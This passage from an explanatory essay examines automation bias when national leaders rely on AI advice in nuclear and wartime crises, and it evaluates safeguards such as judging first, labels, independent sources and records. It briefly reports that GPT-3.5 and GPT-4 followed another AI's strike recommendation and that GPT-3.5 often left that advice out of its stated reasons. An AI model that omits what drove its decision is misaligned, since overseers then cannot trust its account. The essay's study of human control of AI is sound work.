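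The last row matters most for strategic advice. An alarm that a leader should almost ignore on a quiet day becomes very strong evidence if an attack was already fairly likely. Petrov could dismiss his alarm partly because he did not expect an attack, although the KGB was looking for signs of one under RYAN. An AI adviser could affect the response to an alarm without any connection to the sensors. If it had wrongly persuaded a president that the daily chance of attack was 1 in 1,000, the same single alarm would seem to mean a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent.

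### An experiment modelled on Petrov's situation

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position similar to Petrov's. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had a minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

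In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people who had always found it reliable, 31.4 per cent launched one, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI advice and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

A recommendation based on the same 25 indicators should have added little, but participants had only about four seconds to read each one. Relying on an adviser that had been right four times and could apparently read faster was therefore partly sensible. The decision to launch was less sensible, because even if the estimate of 67 per cent was correct, there was a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war against a country that was not about to attack.

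The thesis is suggestive but weak evidence about leaders. The percentages imply that about 11 of 35 people launched with the reliable AI, and 3 of 34 without it, so the main result depends on eight people's choices in one scenario. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received human advice, as Tao acknowledges, so a confident human analyst might have had the same effect. A president would probably be far more reluctant to launch than a survey participant, but could also have had months of good advice from the system instead of four answers.

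Tao gave the same test to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the apparently reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Five of GPT-3.5's nine explanations for launching did not include the advice. If current models behave similarly, one AI would be a poor check on another's warning.

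### Would AI make false alarms safer?

Horowitz gives the case for AI as well as against it. An algorithm that recognised a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think, and tired or poorly trained people make mistakes too. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he suggests asking who did the job before and how well, since a system that makes many errors might still be better than an exhausted officer watching a screen.

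Faster warning would help only if governments let leaders use the time it saved. Two more minutes would be valuable to a president who has five, and could allow radar to confirm or contradict the satellite data. But if commanders used the faster warning to shorten the whole process, the president would have no more time than before.

Horowitz also explains why an AI warning system might fail when a country most needs it. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are no real ones. He points out that human operators learn from the same simulations. But people can also use knowledge from outside the simulation, as Petrov did when he considered how the Americans would start a war. An adversary might also deceive or hack the system.

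The main disagreement is about how people would respond to such a system. Horowitz expects trust to change over time. When a technology is new, people may trust it more than it deserves. After some failures they may trust it too little, even once it has improved, and eventually their trust may match its accuracy. This pattern is plausible for a system people use every day, but it is much less reassuring for one that might get its first real test in a nuclear crisis, when learning from failure would be too dangerous.

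Pogrebna and Paul's report for the European Leadership Network, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026), offers some evidence of misplaced confidence in AI. It describes a workshop where younger members of the network, including military advisers and behavioural scientists, used AI tools in a simulated nuclear crisis. Some trusted the model too much, and one comment was that "the AI gave us confidence". Others complained that they didn't know what its objective was. Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it supported their views and dismiss it when it didn't. In a real alert, that habit would be most dangerous in a leader who already expected an attack. The findings are impressions from one workshop with a prototype, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

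How much risk a government takes with AI may also depend on its other weapons. Horowitz argues that a country confident it could retaliate after an attack has less reason to speed up its decisions. He worries more about countries such as North Korea, which might fear losing their leaders or weapons before they could respond.

### What human control covers

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, Britain and France have also ruled out giving AI a role in key nuclear decisions.

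The agreement between Biden and Xi rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but it does not cover an AI system that interprets satellite data, estimates the chance that an attack is real or recommends a response, because a person would still give the order.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". "Informing" covers at least some of the advice the president receives. But an officer who reads and approves an AI-written assessment is also a human in the loop, so AI-written advice can still reach the president.

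In the 2026 interview, Horowitz said the United States had made clear that it did not want AI deep inside nuclear command. He also thought some use of AI in early warning was inevitable, because nuclear commanders rely partly on sensors that armed forces also use for conventional war. A government could ban AI from its nuclear systems and still send them data that an AI had already processed.

Such promises are even harder to apply to advice from outside those systems. If a president had spent the previous week asking a chatbot about the enemy's intentions, its answers could determine whether he saw an alarm as a probable malfunction or as the attack he had been expecting.

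## Which safeguards would work for leaders?

Nobody seems to have tested a safeguard against automation bias on a sitting head of government. Some safeguards have worked better than others in experiments on other people, but a leader also needs one that still works in a crisis. Safeguards that depend on the leader's own alertness look weakest, because a crisis leaves little time or attention for them. Safeguards that staff apply before the advice reaches the leader look more promising, although fewer experiments support them. For example, staff can mark which claims came from an AI system or find evidence from other sources.

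### Training

Training should help people recognise when a system is likely to be wrong and check it then. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this on a flight simulator in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Participants who had learned about automation bias followed fewer of the automated aid's wrong instructions, but they still missed events that it failed to flag. A course would likewise do little for a leader whose AI system leaves a warning out of the morning briefing, because the leader would have nothing to question.

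People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people diagnosed faults in a simulated control system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong one. In Tao's simulated nuclear crises, people who had already seen the AI make an obvious mistake were hardly more likely to launch a strike than people who had no AI advice. The West Point cadets' lower error rate is weaker evidence for training, because they differed from the civilians in many other ways.

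An Australian National University project that ran from 2022 to 2025 recommended teaching political and military leaders that AI systems work by statistical inference and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses" (Erskine, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*). Leaders would have to learn this before a crisis, and few have time for a course. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, proposed in 2024 that experts offer short, optional briefings just before national security meetings that depend on AI-assisted intelligence. These briefings would fit a leader's schedule, but the leaders who trust AI most are probably the most likely to skip an optional briefing.

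Staff could give a new prime minister ten AI-written answers about a country she knows well, plant errors in three of them, and show her afterwards which errors she missed. The lesson would go out of date, since the next model will make different mistakes. The exercise could also backfire if she caught all three errors and concluded that she would always notice them.

### Judging first

A leader who writes down her own judgement before seeing the AI's has to think about the question, and can later see how far the advice moved her. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of prompting people to think. They asked 199 people to swap an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion,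 some waited for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

These designs reduced over-reliance, compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This matters for heads of government, who can stop using a tool that annoys them.

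Even in a crisis, a leader could write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, because a note such as "30 per cent chance they are bluffing, mainly because they haven't moved any fuel" takes less than a minute. Staff could make this easier by putting the question on the first page of a memo and the AI's estimate on the second.

The main drawback is that people who commit to a view first may also resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A leader with firm opinions may need encouragement to take advice more seriously, since the experiments on power suggest that she already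 gives it too little weight.

A leader who knows nothing about the subject might write down an arbitrary number and then defend it, so the form should let her answer "I don't know". Judging first also can't help much if an AI system has already chosen which reports she reads, because those reports will have shaped her first judgement.

### Accountability for accuracy

People may check a machine more carefully if they expect to answer for their mistakes. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were told they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance.

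Accountability often works less well outside a laboratory. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it makes people think more carefully only when they know in advance that they will have to explain to a well-informed audience how they reached their decision, and can't guess that audience's views. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

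A president usually knows what his party thinks, and his aides know what he thinks. An official who expects to answer only for the outcome may also follow the AI to protect himself, as Michael Hay argued about military officers. So accountability probably suits analysts better than leaders. An inspector with no stake in the policy could pick a few AI-assisted estimates at random each week and ask the analysts to show how they checked them. This would take no time during a crisis, because analysts would already have the habit of checking. An inquiry that questions a prime minister years after a war gives leaders a much weaker incentive to check.

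### A second pair of eyes

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues found no benefit from adding a second person. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid did not report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions when other information in the simulator contradicted them.

A leader's advisers could fail in the same way if they all read the same AI summary. The crew members in the experiment shared a task and a set of instruments, so it doesn't show that second opinions are useless. A prime minister might do better to give her second adviser a different job, such as reading the original reports without seeing the summary. She could do this in most crises if someone has kept the originals and the adviser has time to read the relevant ones.

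### Explanations

Explanations should let leaders reject badly reasoned advice, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. Romeo and Conti's review links both simplistic and very demanding explanations to misplaced trust. Among Israeli military personnel, explanations reduced aversion to an AI targeting system, which is helpful if they had been rejecting good advice but harmful if the advice is bad.

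Explanations work better when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's route took much less effort than solving the maze. Strategic advice is rarely that easy to check. A leader who asks why a rival will back down gets an argument she can judge only by how plausible it sounds. But if she asks which satellite image shows the rival's launchers leaving, an aide can look at the image.

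This kind of question is practical in a crisis that lasts hours or days. It fails when the image is real but the AI has left out another that shows the launchers returning. Someone would have to look separately for contrary evidence.

### Dissent around the leader

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system in which a president hears advisers argue for competing options before choosing one. George set three conditions. No side should be much weaker than the others in power, information, analytical staff or debating skill. The president or a close aide has to oversee the process, and there has to be enough time for a real debate.

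AI can make the first condition easier or harder to meet. A small foreign ministry could use a good model to produce analysis that matches the defence ministry's. If only the defence ministry has access to that model, the imbalance gets worse. If both use it, they may make different recommendations based on the same mistaken forecast.

John F. Kennedy's advisers argued for most of a week before he announced the blockade of Cuba, so George's system can work in a fast-moving crisis, though not in the few minutes of a nuclear alert. It also fails if the leader signals which side he favours, since ambitious advisers will then change sides.

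Leaders sometimes appoint a devil's advocate when nobody disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this practice with real disagreement in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups produced more solutions, and better ones, when a member sincerely held the minority view than when someone played devil's advocate. Listeners may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know someone was told to make it.

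An AI system that argues against a plan on request is also playing a role. Its objections may still moderate a leader's views, as they did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, but a president who finds them biased can stop using the system. Giving the model to a minister who already has doubts may be more useful. The minister can use it to find evidence, then argue the case in front of colleagues and resign if the president ignores it.

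Some governments have made dissent an official task. After the Chilcot inquiry criticised Britain's decision to invade Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook, *The Good Operation* (2018), which tells planners that anyone can raise a challenge. In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses outside experts, wargames and red teams (groups assigned to attack a plan) to test assumptions.

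Official challengers can also be wrong or serve the leader's wishes. In 1976, outside experts known as Team B disputed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength and persuaded the agency to revise them, but Team B itself exaggerated several Soviet capabilities. Before the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office supplied its own account of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. Its head called criticism of the CIA healthy, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's preferred policy. A president who asked for a challenge to the CIA's doubts about a war could similarly receive an AI-written argument for it.

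### Asking several models

Asking more than one model helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose three models each answer 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, something they share, such as training data, makes all three give the same answer to 60 per cent of the questions, and they err independently on the rest.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
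|---|---|---|
| How often the majority is right | 84% | 79% |
| How often all three agree | 44% | 78% |
| How often they are right when all three agree | 96% | 80% |

When the models share some of their errors, they agree much more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A leader who assumed that the models' errors were independent would be 96 per cent confident in answers that were right only 80 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues found that real models share many errors, but nobody knows how many they share on questions about war.

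Asking several models takes staff only minutes, so this safeguard suits a crisis. The leader has good reason to ask for human analysis if the models disagree, but she learns much less from their agreement than she might think. The safeguard fails if an aide asks five models and forwards only the three answers that agree.

### Labels and stated confidence

A label that shows where staff used AI would let a leader treat AI-based claims differently from ordinary intelligence. If the report on the Chinese ship's cargo had been labeled "a chatbot identified the components; no weapons specialist has checked", commanders would have known what to ask before they prepared a boarding party.

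Labels should apply to individual claims. "AI-assisted" on a document could mean that it contains an AI's guess about a nuclear programme, or that an analyst used AI only to correct the spelling. If nearly every document carries the mark, readers will soon ignore it. A more useful label would show what the AI did, which sources it used and who checked the result.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) that labeling news headlines as AI-generated made people believe them less, even when the headlines were true. A leader might likewise dismiss a sound estimate because of its label, and staff who expect this will be tempted to leave the label off. Someone shortening the memo later may also cut the label. But a leader can read a one-line label in seconds, and labeling is one of the few safeguards that could reveal AI use she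 didn't know about.

Staff should also state how confident they are in each claim, preferably in numbers. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather information first, than those given vague ones. However, when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

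An AI system's estimate that an event is 80 per cent likely is useful only if someone has checked that its forecasts at that level come true about 80 per cent of the time. An agency could check this for a model that makes hundreds of forecasts a year. For a new model or an unprecedented kind of crisis, the agency should label the estimate's reliability as unknown.

### Evidence the AI did not supply

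Before taking any grave action, a government could require at least one source independent of the AI to support the case for it. Nuclear warning already works on this principle, which helped officers dismiss the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Suppose a report of an imminent attack is as likely to be true as false, and an AI system that classifies such reports correctly 75 per cent of the time classifies it as true. The report is then 75 per cent likely to be true. If an equally accurate source with independent errors agrees, the probability rises to 90 per cent (0.5625 ÷ 0.625). That only just reaches the threshold for a strike when a mistaken strike is nine times as harmful as a missed one. But if the second source simply repeats the AI's classification in half of all cases, their agreement makes the report only 81 per cent likely to be true.

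The rule therefore depends on tracing each source to its origin. A foreign intelligence service that agrees with the AI may have asked the same model. A better source would be a spy, an intercepted order or a satellite photograph that a person has examined, though an enemy can fake all three.

The rule also causes leaders to miss more true reports. In the example, both sources would recognise only 56 per cent of them, while the AI alone would recognise 75 per cent. A government that waited for both sources before mobilising its reserves might be unprepared for a real attack, so the rule makes sense for a first strike but not for precautions. A leader can use it whenever her staff have arranged independent sources in advance. If they haven't, she will probably have to choose between breaking the rule and doing nothing.

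### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Requiring a human in the loop, the most common official safeguard, adds almost nothing when the decision-maker is a head of state. A president who orders an attack because a chatbot advised it already meets that requirement, even if his reasons are poor.

To catch an error, a person needs time to examine the advice, information from outside the system, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, and the authority to refuse. Presidents have the authority that junior officers often lack, but may lack the other three. The sociologist Jenny Davis, who contributed to the Australian project, proposes "experts-in-the-loop" to supply the knowledge. Erskine summarises this as making senior officers and intelligence specialists core decision-makers, instead of relying on people with mainly technical skills. These experts would get some training in AI and stay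 current in their own subject. They could still miss an error if all their information had passed through the system.

Neil Renic, another contributor, suggests testing where human control stops being meaningful. Researchers could put decision-makers through virtual-reality exercises, gradually shorten the time available, and observe when they stop weighing the ethics of an action or stop overriding the system. A government could then redesign any procedure that gives leaders less time than they need. Officials could run these exercises with former ministers, though a simulated war would not reproduce the fear of a real one.

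### The Australian National University project

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics, used funding from Australia's defence department to bring together more than twenty researchers, including Renic and Davis. The group organised its work around four "complications" that it expects AI to bring to decisions about war. The table lists some of the group's recommendations.

| Complication | What might go wrong | Selected recommendations |
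|---|---|---|
| AI displaces human judgement | Deterrence weakens and conflicts escalate unintentionally | Limit the uses of AI-assisted warning data; hesitate to use systems that are no more accurate than people |
| Automation bias | Decision-makers accept outputs without question and lose their own skills | Educate leaders; keep experts in the loop; build warnings into systems and avoid making them seem human |
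| Opacity | Decisions for war lose legitimacy because nobody can explain the AI's part in them | Set common rules for buying AI tools for intelligence work; hold regular red-team exercises |
| Changed organisations | AI alters chains of command and the way information moves | Create an AI oversight body; routinely question AI outputs before a crisis; protect the time for checks |

The original text allows that AI might improve organisations as well as harm them. Under the fourth complication, the abridged version that Erskine submitted to the UN Secretary-General mentions only harm, saying that AI is likely to worsen existing faults in how organisations make decisions. The original wording is easier to defend, because nobody has compared governments' decisions about war with and without AI.

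Erskine and Davis point out that a government can build deference into its routines, for example by cutting the time for checking an AI's predictions once the system seems reliable. People then defer to the AI even if no one trusts it too much, because they have no time to question it. Training a president would not solve this problem, but whoever controls the timetable could.

Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of experts in technology, law, ethics and politics. It would advise on decisions to use force and make identifiable people responsible for the AI's part in them. Such a body could approve systems, set rules and review past errors, but it could hardly meet during a missile alert, and a president who consults a chatbot on his own phone would bypass it.

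The recommendations come from the researchers' studies, two workshops and a discussion with Australian officials. Some draw on experiments, such as Lushenko's survey of officers. But the project did not test whether the safeguards reduce errors, so the recommendations are best read as informed proposals.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

In 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration asks states to train personnel who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

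The clause is valuable because governments that endorse it acknowledge the problem, and officials can cite it when requesting money for training. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and training has mixed results. The word "personnel" suits officers and civil servants better than a prime minister. A commercial chatbot that a president consults about a foreign country may not count as military AI. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that states began endorsing that November left this out.

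### Keeping the records

On 28 October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, demanded that President Trump preserve the White House's exchanges with chatbots. In their letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026), they argue that the questions Trump, his staff and his advisers submitted in their official duties, and the answers, are public property under the Presidential Records Act.

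The letter gives three reasons for concern: Trump consulted Grok but not Congress about Venezuela, unsecured chatbots could expose military plans, and the chatbots' owners could manipulate the answers. According to The Korea Times, the White House responded that it keeps every record the law requires.

The law's requirements have been in dispute since the Justice Department declared the Act unconstitutional on 1 April. The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. A week later, Lucas (2026) reported in *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* that a White House spokeswoman had nevertheless promised a "rigorous records retention program".

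In May a federal judge, John Bates, rejected the Justice Department's view and ordered much of the White House to follow the Act. His order covers the National Security Council and the president's advisers, according to *Trump and the Presidential Records Act* (2026) by American Oversight, one of the groups that sued. It also requires staff to preserve work messages sent from private accounts, which the White House's looser April rules had not ensured. But it does not apply to Trump or Vice President JD Vance personally (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). At a hearing in October, appeal judges sharply questioned Trump's argument that presidential records belong to him (Hallas, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, 2026).

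The order therefore covers an adviser who asks a chatbot about Iran but not a president who does the same. There may be another gap when a visitor puts the president's question to a chatbot from a private account, because the only copy of the exchange may belong to the visitor or the chatbot company.

Records make later review possible and give staff a reason to be careful now, but they can't stop a leader from following bad advice in the moment. The public has to wait at least five years after a president leaves office to request them, though Congress and the courts can sometimes see them sooner. Good records would also let researchers start to measure how often AI advice changes decisions. But a leader who expects an opponent to read his saved questions may stop asking a model for the best case against his own plan, or may ask on a device that isn't recorded.

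### Delay and distrust

Safeguards take time, and an adversary may exploit the delay. Osonde Osoba, who also worked on the Australian project, describes a hypothetical state whose procedures for responsible AI slow its decisions so much that it becomes worse at deterring an attack. Renic argues for keeping some slack anyway, because a process with no spare time breaks down when something unexpected happens. Both can be right, since an hour's delay might be fatal when responding to an air raid but harmless when deciding whether to start a war.

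Safeguards can also cause algorithm aversion. A leader and an AI system might disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with the AI right about 700 of them. Without a safeguard, she accepts the AI's answer 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A safeguard that only makes her more sceptical lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, which prevents 60 mistakes but causes 140. If the AI had been right about only 300 of the questions, the same safeguard would have prevented 140 mistakes and caused 60.

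General scepticism helps a leader only if she is more likely than the AI to be right when they disagree. Independent evidence and explanations she can check are better because they can help her tell good advice from bad. Researchers who test a safeguard should measure how much good advice it leads people to reject, as well as how much bad.

A government could decide before a crisis which actions need which checks. Putting forces on alert might need only a labelled estimate, while a first strike would need an independent source and a hearing for anyone who objects. A leader could still waive these rules in an emergency, but she should have to record why.
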